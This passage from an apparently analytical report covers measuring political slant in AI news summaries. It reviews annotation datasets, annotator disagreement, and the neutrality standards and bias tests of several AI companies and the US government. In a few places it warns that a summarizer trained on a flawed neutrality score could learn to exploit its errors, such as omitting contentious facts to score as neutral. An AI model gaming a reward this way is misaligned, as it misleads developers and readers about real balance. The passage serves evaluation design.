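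Agreement on the highlighted passages was poor. Alpha averaged 0.08 for same-sex marriage, 0.23 for smoking, and 0.16 and 0.20 for two rounds on immigration. Card and colleagues consider this version of alpha too harsh, because it penalises annotators who notice the same idea but start or stop highlighting at different words. Annotators also differed in how much they highlighted, with averages ranging from 3.4 to 10 passages per article.

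Coders agreed much more often on an article's primary frame. On immigration, that agreement rose significantly between the first round and a later one with a better codebook and regular feedback, though this wasn't a controlled experiment. Training coders probably helps, and asking them for one judgement about a whole article helps more.

### Loaded wording and selection bias

The codebooks described so far don't separate loaded wording from selection bias. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced BASIL, a dataset that separates the two. For each of 100 events between 2010 and 2019, it includes a report from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators read the three reports together without knowing which outlet published each, and highlighted any passage likely to change how readers felt about one of the main people or groups in the story.

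They then labeled the passage as lexical bias, which is loaded wording, or informational bias, which is slanted selection of facts. Roughly, a passage is lexical if an editor could remove the slant by rewording it. Fox described the Republican Paul Ryan as facing "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions", and milder words would fix that. The *New York Times*, reporting that Donald Trump had reversed a decision on importing elephant trophies, mentioned a photograph of Trump's son holding a severed elephant tail, a detail that would slant the story however it was worded.

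The annotators marked 1,727 passages, 1,249 (72 percent) for selection bias and 478 (28 percent) for loaded wording. Loaded wording was concentrated in the first quarter of articles, whereas selection bias appeared throughout. Almost half of the selection bias was inside quotations, so a summarizer can pass on slant even when it quotes accurately.

The 72 percent figure is rough because annotators often marked different passages before discussing their work. Their agreement on F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.34 for selection bias and 0.14 for loaded wording. They then resolved their differences in a final version. Their original marks matched that version better, at 0.70 and 0.56, but this isn't an independent check because they helped produce it. The finding that selection bias is more common seems safer than the exact figure, since it made up 69 to 74 percent of the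 marked passages at each outlet.

BASIL also contains a real example of the rare-label problem. Annotators recorded whether each passage targeted someone directly or through another person, and 88 percent were direct. One pair of annotators agreed on 93.7 percent of these labels but scored only 0.12 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement.

Annotators can't highlight an omission, because a missing fact has no words to mark. In the riot summary, they could mark the police union's forecast but not the absence of the 12-city study. Comparing reports partly solves this problem. When BASIL's annotators disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or slant, they checked the other two reports and took the detail as probably relevant if another outlet had included it. The same comparison can show what a report left out if annotators look for details that appear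 only in the other reports.

### Labels inherited from the outlet

Coding by hand is slow, so many researchers borrow labels from organisations that rate whole outlets, such as AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. News outlets rarely declare their politics, as Hernandes (2024) points out in *LLMs left, right, and center*, so these ratings are a practical way to gather sources from different sides. But they cause problems when every article inherits its outlet's label. If a left-leaning site and a right-leaning site both reprint the wire report on the council vote, the same text enters the dataset once as "left" and once as "right".

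BASIL shows that an outlet's label can be right on average and still wrong about a particular article. Its annotators judged the leaning of each article, and *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) notes that all three outlets had published many centrist articles. In 17 of the 100 sets, the annotators' ranking reversed the expected order, with Fox placed as more liberal or the *Huffington Post* as more conservative. Fan and colleagues reasonably take the low number of reversals as support for the outlets' reputations.

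A model trained on labels that articles inherit from their outlets may also learn to recognize the outlet instead of the slant, perhaps from its house style. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) warns that a test won't expose this if its articles come from the same outlets as the training articles. It cites a contest on detecting hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news, in which the top systems did best when their builders used only articles that people had labeled individually. A summarizer rewarded by an outlet detector could learn to avoid one outlet's style while keeping that outlet's choice of facts.

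### Language models as coders

A language model can apply a codebook to millions of texts, so it is the obvious candidate for a grader. *Computational frame analysis revisited* compared trained human coders with generative models such as GPT and Claude, and with smaller and older kinds of language model, using 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. The tasks were to pick out relevant articles, develop a codebook and detect frames. The researchers wrote a new codebook and labeled articles themselves because models may have seen the standard datasets during training.

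The human coders consistently did better than the generative models, and the smaller models sometimes did too. The researchers always needed some human labels to tell which model suited a task. The generative models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better, but a developer would still need human labels to know that.

Models may have difficulty detecting bias partly because they lack context. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* describes a system that could use other coverage of the same event to detect selection bias in BASIL. On centrist articles, its F1 score was 45.5 out of 100, compared with 42.7 for a system without that context, but it showed no significant gain on right-leaning articles. Poor labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found in *Left, Right, or Center?* that models matched AllSides labels poorly,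 but the paper describes those labels as coarse.

### Partisanship in television news

The most encouraging results for automated measurement come from television. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 408,464 episodes broadcast by six American channels between 2013 and early 2025. The researchers split the transcripts into 3.5 million segments of about 800 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored a sample of the segments on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and the researchers trained a smaller, cheaper model on those scores to rate the rest.

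Three trained research assistants scored 250 segments. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with their average, and matched individual assistants' scores about as well as those matched each other. An older method rates a text by how closely its phrases resemble those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Its ratings correlated at only 0.23 with the same human scores, so a list of partisan phrases from one setting may be nearly useless in another.

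A score alone doesn't explain what makes a segment partisan. Dutta and colleagues read GPT-4o's explanations of its scores and drew out eight recurring features. The model then recorded whether each feature was present in a segment, and a linear regression estimated how much each one moved the score:

| Feature of the segment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Supports Republican viewpoints | +17.1 |
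| Negative about Democratic viewpoints | +8.6 |
| Blames Democrats | +6.8 |
| Supports Democratic viewpoints | −10.4 |
| Blames Republicans | −9.1 |
| Negative about Republican viewpoints | −8.2 |
| Inflammatory or derogatory language | +1.2 |
| Focus on factual reporting | 0.0 |

A segment with none of the features gets 50.4, almost exactly the midpoint. One that supports Republican viewpoints and is negative about Democratic ones gets 50.4 + 17.1 + 8.6, or about 76. On segments not used to fit the regression, these eight yes/no answers explained 73 percent of the variance in the scores. A neural network that used the full transcript explained 80 percent.

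The 73 percent partly reflects how GPT-4o reasons, since the same model supplied the scores, the explanations behind the features and the feature labels. Dutta and colleagues partly addressed this. The six partisan features kept their direction when the researchers combined GPT-4o's labels with human ones, and the main findings held up with four other models, including xAI's Grok, which earlier research had placed further to the right. Support, criticism and blame seem to account for much of what people recognise as partisanship on television, though the exact percentage is less certain.

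Loaded language adds almost nothing in the table, but that doesn't make it harmless. Both sides use it, and insults aimed at Republicans go with lower scores while those aimed at Democrats go with higher ones. These opposite associations tend to cancel out if a feature records only whether insults are present, so a grader should record the target of loaded wording.

The channels also expressed their partisanship in different ways. Fox News supported Republican viewpoints in 69.8 percent of segments and was negative about Democratic ones in 61.6 percent. MSNBC was more often negative about Republican viewpoints (52.5 percent of segments) than supportive of Democratic ones (39.3 percent). CNN had the same pattern at lower levels (35.0 and 22.7 percent). The odds of combining praise for its own side with attacks on the other were about three times as high for Fox as for MSNBC. A neutrality test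 that checked only for attacks would miss much of the slant in summaries of Fox and would treat the two channels unequally.

The study gives further reason to distrust outlet labels. On Fox, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 while *Special Report with Bret Baier* averaged 68.1. MSNBC's typical score moved from 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020, so a label from the earlier period would have been badly out of date in the later one.

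ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to 50, partly because they used less partisan language on every topic. They also spent about three-quarters of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport, where all the channels were less partisan. A channel or summarizer can therefore lower its average score by avoiding divisive stories.

### Which measures are sound enough to train on

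A measure has to meet a higher standard when it is used for training than when it is used for research. A researcher comparing two channels can tolerate a lot of random error because it averages out over thousands of segments. Some random error averages out in training too, but training also reinforces whatever raises the reward, so the model will learn to exploit any consistent error in the measure.

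This rules out using labels that articles inherit from their outlets as a reward, and highlighted passages are too unreliable to use on their own. An overall partisanship score has better support, but Dutta and colleagues validated theirs on long television segments that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Summaries of a single story are shorter and probably differ less in slant, so they are harder to tell apart. A summary can also get a neutral score of 50 by leaving out everything contentious. The score is therefore risky as the main reward, but once people have checked it on summaries, it is useful for tracking the average slant of thousands of them.

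Narrow questions about visible features of the text are a better basis for training. Whom does the summary blame for the violence? Does it attribute that claim? Does it mention the study? The last two take the yes/no form used by Semetko and Valkenburg, and much of the content of all three comes from Matthes and Kohring's elements. A developer can check each question separately and discard those on which people can't agree.

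Comparing reports of the same event, as BASIL's annotators did, can supply a list of facts to ask about. Seven items appear in at least two of the three council reports: the vote, the injuries to officers, the injuries to others, the police account, the organisers' account, the union's forecast and the 12-city study. The riot summary and the study summary each contain three of these, so counting facts isn't enough. The questions also have to check whether related facts appear together, because the riot summary mentions the injuries to officers but not those to others, and the union's forecast but not the 12-city study.

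The list also omits the supporters' main reason for the vote, that immigrants could report crimes without fearing deportation, because only the left-leaning report included it. Someone who knows the issue would have to add it. Two or more people should then answer the questions for a few hundred summaries, including some deliberately slanted ones, before a model takes over the grading.

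## Neutrality standards published by AI companies and governments

Developers can draw rubric questions from existing neutrality standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed standards for political neutrality, other AI companies have published shorter ones, and the US government has set one for the models it buys. Most of these standards are written for chatbots answering questions about politics. Summarizing news is different because the source article has already framed the event, and the user usually wants to know what happened rather than who is right.

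### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so the Spec's rules on objectivity amount to a neutrality target.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has different rules for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the model should follow the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should plainly condemn fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. On controversial topics, it should avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing someone. It should also describe significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each, with more attention to views with wider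 acceptance and better evidence.

These rules would remove "round up" and "shield illegal immigrants" from a summary of the council story, but they make a large exception for quotations. A model could quote the union president's line about telling criminals that the city will look the other way and leave out the organisers without breaking any rule about wording. BASIL's annotators often found selection bias inside quotations.

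A related OpenAI rule comes closer to addressing selection bias. It forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and its examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The rule is hard to apply to a summarizer that repeats the slant of a right-leaning report, because the summarizer has no agenda of its own and has only kept what the reporter put first.

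The Spec's honesty rules also cover lying by omission, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The 12-city study would probably change how a reader understood the riot summary. But every summary leaves out most of its source, so a developer would need a further rule to decide which omissions matter.

It is also unclear what the model should do when a user pastes in a partisan article. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Objectivity is a user-level default, so users and developers can override it, but only explicitly. Quoted text and web pages have no authority unless someone grants it, so the right-leaning report can't override the default. But "summarize this article" is an explicit instruction, and most people who type it want to know what the article says. The summary could open with the injured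 officers, as the report does, or with the vote. None of the worked examples under the objectivity heading involves an article, so the choice depends on how the developer interprets the request.

A model or a grader may learn as much from the examples as from the rules. One example asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer gives the case in favour first, and it says that higher taxes "can" bring benefits but "may" or "could" cause harm. An approved answer about affirmative action also puts supporters before critics. The order probably follows the question, and a question about cutting taxes might well produce the reverse. But a news summary has no question to follow, so the developer has to decide which side to present first.

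Adding a perspective can itself introduce slant. In another example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI wants the model to answer with a warm yes. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the answer adds thoughts about the country's unfinished work on equality, because this implies there is a correct way to celebrate. A summarizer that added a paragraph on the history of immigration enforcement to the council story would risk the same fault, even if the paragraph were accurate.

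Developers who build on OpenAI's models can replace the objective default with a viewpoint they choose. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI expects it to comply. OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know about the instruction. A news app could therefore run a slanted summarizer on a model whose published default is objectivity. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it says third-party customization must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

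### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec twice in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August revision clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to requests such as "summarize how the protesters attacked the police" when nobody has established that they did.

The October revision was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a document organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the two 2026 versions, shows that "Seek the truth together" is no longer a main heading. The rules on objectivity were under that heading in the October 2025 text.

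Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept "stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively". Users and developers can still request a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

This matters more now that chatbots remember earlier conversations. The new version has a section on using memories and other context, and 日本時事新聞 notes that the model must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. If someone has complained about the police for months and then asks for a summary of the council story, the model should not conclude that this person wants the left-leaning version. The user-level default already required an explicit request in 2025, so the revision seems to confirm that rule.

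In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them philosophically and practically similar. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Some older examples have the same problem, such as one where a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the model should say yes without pretending that the question is complex. This example rules out false balance in a case where it was already unlikely. A summarizer needs examples like the 12-city study and the union's forecast, where the evidence favours one side but doesn't settle the matter.

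### OpenAI's five axes of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) turned the Spec's rules into a test. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts, which range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative, where "charged" means emotionally charged. For example, the neutral prompt on the southern border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

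OpenAI used a model, GPT-5 thinking, to grade each answer for five kinds of problems, which OpenAI calls axes. The grader listed the problems on each axis, scored the axis, and then gave a final score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard and used them to check the grader while refining the grader's instructions.

Few of the axes would find anything wrong with the riot summary of the council story:

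| Axis | What the grader looks for | In the riot summary |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Language that dismisses the user's political viewpoint | Nothing |
| User escalation | Language that amplifies the stance in the prompt | Depends on whether a pasted article counts as part of the prompt |
| Personal political expression | Opinions that the model presents as its own | Nothing |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasis on one perspective, or omission of others | Omits the study, the injured protesters and the supporters' reasons |
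| Political refusals | Declining to answer without a valid reason | Nothing |

Asymmetric coverage is by far the most relevant axis for news summaries, but it has an exception for users who have requested a one-sided explanation. A grader could apply that exception to a request to summarize a one-sided article. A developer adapting this test to news should specify in the grader's instructions whether the exception covers such requests. The developer should also report asymmetric coverage separately, since good results on the other axes could mask a poor result on this one in a combined score.

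The four models that OpenAI tested in 2025 have all been superseded, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The older two had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and did worse on charged ones. When they showed bias, they usually expressed personal opinions, covered the sides unevenly or amplified the prompt's slant.

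Charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. This could be a real difference in the models, but some of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts are not exact counterparts. The liberal border prompt asks why the country funds a policy, while the conservative one asks why the country doesn't adopt one.

Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero, so a score of 0.05, on its own, might be a small failure or as good as the reference. If such a score is used as a reward, then once a model's answers score as well as the reference answers, further training would push the model past OpenAI's own examples of objectivity and towards whatever else lowers the grader's score. Measuring the distance from a reference summary would be safer than rewarding every step towards zero.

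OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of responses showed any sign of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1 percent of political responses. For a tool that only summarizes disputed news, the rate among political responses would be the relevant one.

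OpenAI left out behaviour tied to web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. This is a reasonable way to isolate the model, but it is also the biggest gap for news, because chatbots commonly deliver news by searching for reports and condensing them. Even a perfectly even-handed model will produce a slanted summary if its search tool returns three versions of the right-leaning report.

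### Anthropic's character traits

Anthropic defines "even-handedness" as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. According to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay accurate and comprehensive, represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. This test resembles Stray's approval standard.

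Anthropic puts these aims into Claude's system prompt and also trains Claude on them. What it calls character training uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are closer to a set of written traits. Anthropic has trained models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and has published seven examples, written in the first person. They include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, acknowledging traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints, and not using rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

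Most of the traits are about what Claude does with opinions, its own or the user's. They give a summarizer little guidance, because a summary of the council story can slant heavily without expressing an opinion. The trait about not being identifiable is the most useful. A reader of the riot summary might well guess that a conservative wrote it, so training on this trait should discourage such summaries. But a summary that reported only the 7 to 4 vote would also pass, even though it would leave out the dispute.

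Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, keeps the main points of the 2025 list, including balanced information on contested questions, neutral terminology and reticence about political opinions. It also warns against false balance and says that where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly. For the council story, this would support reporting the 12-city result as a finding and the union's prediction as a prediction, but it doesn't determine how prominent each should be.

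Neither company applies its default everywhere. Anthropic says customers who build on Claude through its API don't have to follow these standards, as long as they comply with its usage policy. The maker of a news app therefore has to write its own neutrality standard.

### Paired prompts

To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the answers. The November 2025 version used 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results on three criteria:

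- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats or sentences with "however" and "although".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

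| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

These figures are also out of date, since newer models have replaced the ones in the table. Even when they were current, they were an imperfect way to rank the models. Anthropic designed the test, trained two of the models in it and supplied the main grader, although other graders gave broadly similar results. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt told it to behave as Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic found that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Anthropic treats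 the top four as about equal.

A model can score high on even-handedness while writing one-sided text. Many of the tasks ask for persuasive essays or arguments for a position, and a model does well if it writes equally good ones for each side. This would explain how Gemini could come first on even-handedness while acknowledging opposing views in fewer than a third of its answers. Serving both sides equally is a sensible goal for a writing assistant, but a news summarizer gives all its readers the same text, so it can't make up for a slanted summary by writing an equally slanted one for someone else.

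Anthropic names seven of the nine task types: reasoning, formal writing, narratives, analytical questions, analysis, opinion and humour. None of the seven gives the model an article to summarize. The closest is analysis, in which the model evaluates the evidence for a claim, but the model chooses that evidence itself. A high score therefore doesn't show which facts a model would keep when summarizing an article it was given.

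A developer could still adapt the method by giving the model the council story and its mirror image, as in the symmetry test. A model would then fail the even-handedness criterion if it gave the police union two sentences in one version and the immigrants' group half a sentence in the other.

The criterion on opposing perspectives would need rewriting for summaries. Counting "however" and "although" works passably for essays, where a caveat at least suggests that the writer has considered another view, but a model could satisfy the criterion by adding "although critics disagree" to the end of a one-sided summary. Entman's objection to scattering a few opposing facts through a story applies fully here. A better test would check whether the summary gives the other side's actual reason, such as the supporters' argument that immigrants could report crimes without fearing deportation.

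### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published less. Google states in its guidelines for the Gemini app that answers on divisive topics should present several points of view in a balanced way, unless the user asks for a particular one. This is close to OpenAI's default but lacks its detail about evidence and subjective terms.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics and said it wanted a model that could articulate both sides. Its evidence was mainly about refusals. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, and that unequal refusals were below 1 percent. Seven months later, Anthropic measured a 9 percent refusal rate for Llama 4 and found it the least even-handed of the models it compared.

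Both sets of results could be right, because the companies used different prompts, and a model can answer both sides while giving one of them a much better essay. A claim that a model is "politically balanced" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which test produced it. Counting refusals is also of little use for judging news summaries. All three summaries of the council story would pass, because the model did what the user asked each time.

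xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach with Grok. In system prompts that it made public in mid-2025, it instructed the model to look for sources representing all parties when analysing current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The first instruction addresses something that the OpenAI and Anthropic tests leave out, namely where the facts come from. Applied to the council vote, it should lead the model to the organisers' account as well as the police account. The second is riskier. A model that starts by distrusting news outlets may discount their reporting along with their opinions, and someone has to decide which viewpoints in a news report are subjective.

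### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy, and leaves companies free to sell other models to the public. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model should be truthful, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
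- **Ideological neutrality:** the model should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its developer should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order was partly a response to embarrassing outputs. It criticizes a model whose output said that a person should not be misgendered even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes nearly the same question as a worked example, and gives "Yes" as the correct answer to whether misgendering would be acceptable.

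The second principle is a weak definition of neutrality. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is associated with the left, so the text would fail a symmetry test. Its defenders can reply that this is an example and that the principle covers partisan judgements of every kind. But the order contains no method for recognising a partisan judgement, so a vendor and an agency could disagree about whether the study summary was partisan and both cite the order.

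The exception for visible judgements makes compliance easier, because the order allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under the guidance, agencies collect basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy and a technical description of the model or system, and require a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, such as bias evaluation results, when they need it.

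A developer selling a summarizer to an agency therefore has a practical reason to publish its neutrality target and test results. The guidance doesn't specify a target, so two vendors could both comply even if one weighted views by evidence and the other gave every side equal space.

The truth-seeking principle is more useful for the council story than the neutrality principle. Nobody knows who started the violence, and the accounts conflict, so a model should acknowledge the uncertainty. A summary that blamed the protesters would violate the truth-seeking principle regardless of its political slant.

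### Which framing choices the standards cover

The published standards cover a summarizer's choices of wording, selection, order and cause unevenly:

| Standard | Wording | Selection | Order | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Avoid subjective terms, except when quoting or citing | Describe significant views fairly | Nothing | General rules on accuracy and uncertainty |
| OpenAI's five axes | Language that dismisses or inflames | Asymmetric coverage | Nothing | Nothing specific |
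| Anthropic's list of behaviours | Neutral terminology | Several perspectives where there is no consensus | Nothing | General rule on accuracy |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Partly, through comparison of the two answers | Similar depth and evidence in both answers | Nothing | Nothing |
| US executive order | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing | Acknowledge uncertainty |

One of OpenAI's five axes and one of Anthropic's three criteria measure refusals, which correspond to none of these choices. Refusals may still matter for a summarizer that refuses political news, but counting them is enough to detect the problem.

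The standards give selection the most attention, but always in terms of viewpoints. They require a model to include the other side's perspective, but a summary can do that and still omit important facts. The two-views summary, for example, quotes supporters and opponents of the measure but leaves out the 12-city study. It would probably satisfy OpenAI's axis on asymmetric coverage and Anthropic's preference for several perspectives. Only the general rules on evidence and comprehensiveness would count against it, and a grader could apply those only if it had seen the source articles.

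The rules on causes have a similar weakness. They would stop a model from stating without evidence that protesters started the violence, but not from writing that "three police officers were hurt when a protest outside city hall turned violent", which is accurate but suggests the protesters were responsible. They might also miss the opposite fault. If footage later showed officers charging the crowd, "eleven protesters were hurt" would still be true but would leave out who hurt them. A news rubric therefore needs a separate question about whether the summary identifies who did something when that is known.

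None of the standards has a rule about order. Anthropic mentions only an extreme version, in which both answers in a pair would have to place a word such as "although" within the first ten words. It rejects this because wording varies naturally even in balanced answers, so models would rarely pass. That is a fair objection to fixing the position of a single word in an essay, but order matters more in a news summary, which may be only forty words long and which many readers will stop reading after the first sentence. Order is also easy to check. A developer can record whether each summary opens with the decision or the disorder, and count how often the police account precedes the protesters' across a few hundred stories.

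## Collecting ratings when annotators disagree

A program can check which fact a summary puts first, but fairness is a matter of judgement, and people with different politics often judge the same summary differently. A developer who collects ratings from annotators has to work out what their disagreements mean before turning the ratings into a reward.

### The hostile media effect

People who care about a dispute tend to see balanced coverage of it as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians by Christian militiamen in refugee camps in Lebanon. Much of the coverage was about Israel's share of the responsibility. Sixty-eight of the students were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab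 and 49 had neutral or mixed feelings.

They all watched the same six news segments, and then rated the treatment of Israel from 1 (strongly biased against) to 9 (strongly biased in favour):

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
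| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The two sides disagreed about both what the programmes contained and whether they were fair. The disagreement about fairness remained after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for the disagreement about content. Someone who believes the facts overwhelmingly support one side will find an even-handed report unfair, even if they agree with others about what it contains.

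The students were recalling half an hour of television, whereas an annotator can reread a forty-word summary and count the references. Short texts and narrow questions should therefore reduce disagreement about what a summary contains, but they won't settle how much space the police union deserves.

Hiring neutral annotators doesn't solve the problem either. The neutral students' ratings were closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every measure, but this doesn't prove that group right, because the neutral students who knew more about the conflict gave ratings midway between the two sides. Partisans who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab students. Knowledge and emotional involvement were closely correlated, so the separate effect of knowledge is uncertain. Still, a developer who recruits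 well-informed annotators, as Forum AI recommends, may get more disagreement.

The effect doesn't always appear. In an earlier study, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the 1980 election after it was over, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those people felt strongly about either candidate. Later research has often found the effect, and Feroz and Kunst call it remarkably robust across topics, media formats and countries. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, reports that the effect is stronger in people with more extreme party affiliations. It will probably be stronger in ratings of immigration stories than in ratings of stories about road repairs.

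### How annotators' politics affects their labels

Annotators told to ignore their politics still disagree, partly along political lines. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (*MBIC*, 2021) asked 784 Americans to label news sentences as biased or impartial and to leave their personal preferences aside. Ten people labeled each of 1,700 sentences. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.21, and 149 sentences had no majority label. Agreement was higher among annotators with similar politics, especially among liberals.

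When Fan and colleagues built the BASIL dataset, annotators sometimes mistook the mention of a policy they disliked for criticism of the politician who supported it. For example, a liberal annotator might mark the bare fact that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as negative bias. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites experiments in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge also affected how they judged a text's stance.

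These effects matter more because several annotator pools lean left. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that the MBIC pool was 44.3 percent left, 29.1 percent centre and 26.7 percent right. In a dataset on global warming, 46 percent of annotators were Democrats and 21.2 percent were Republicans. Nearly half the annotators for *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a collection of Dutch news articles, placed themselves on the left and about 20 percent on the right. The paper discusses rescaling the ratings to allow for this but does not settle on a method.

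*Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) used a statistical model to estimate the stance of each sentence separately from the bias of each annotator, and the same method could correct ratings of summaries. If an annotator calls nearly every summary left-leaning, the model would give less weight to that person's next "left-leaning" rating. This works for a constant bias, but it would miss an annotator who is fair about taxes and harsh about immigration, unless the model estimated a separate bias for each topic.

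### Carelessness, vague instructions and differing values

Annotators also disagree for reasons unrelated to politics. A developer can usually distinguish the causes by recording each annotator's politics and asking them to rate a few summaries twice, some days apart.

| Cause | People on the same side | People on opposite sides | The same person, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One person disagrees with the rest | No pattern | Often changes the answer |
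| Vague instructions | Disagree | Disagree about as much | May or may not change the answer |
| Differing values | Mostly agree | Disagree | Usually gives the same answer |

Attention checks catch some careless annotators. Feroz and Kunst hid three instructions such as "please select 7" among their questions, and planned to exclude anyone who failed two. Spinde and colleagues paid a small bonus for each highlighted word that at least one other annotator had also highlighted, and deducted money for words nobody else chose. This discourages random highlighting, but it also penalizes people who honestly notice something the others don't, and in a mostly liberal pool this will happen more often to conservatives.

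When annotators disagree because the instructions are vague, the developer should rewrite the question and collect new ratings. If the question is "Is this summary of the council vote balanced?", one annotator may count the sentences given to each position while another checks whether the summary mentions the 12-city study. They can disagree this way even if both are careful and have the same politics. If the new ratings show more agreement within each political side but the gap between the sides remains, that gap probably reflects values.

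That gap between annotators' ratings is worth keeping because a neutrality target needs the information in it. Discussing differences until everyone agrees, as BASIL's annotators did, corrects oversights. But if a liberal persuades a conservative that a phrase is harmless, the final label doesn't show that some conservatives will object to it.

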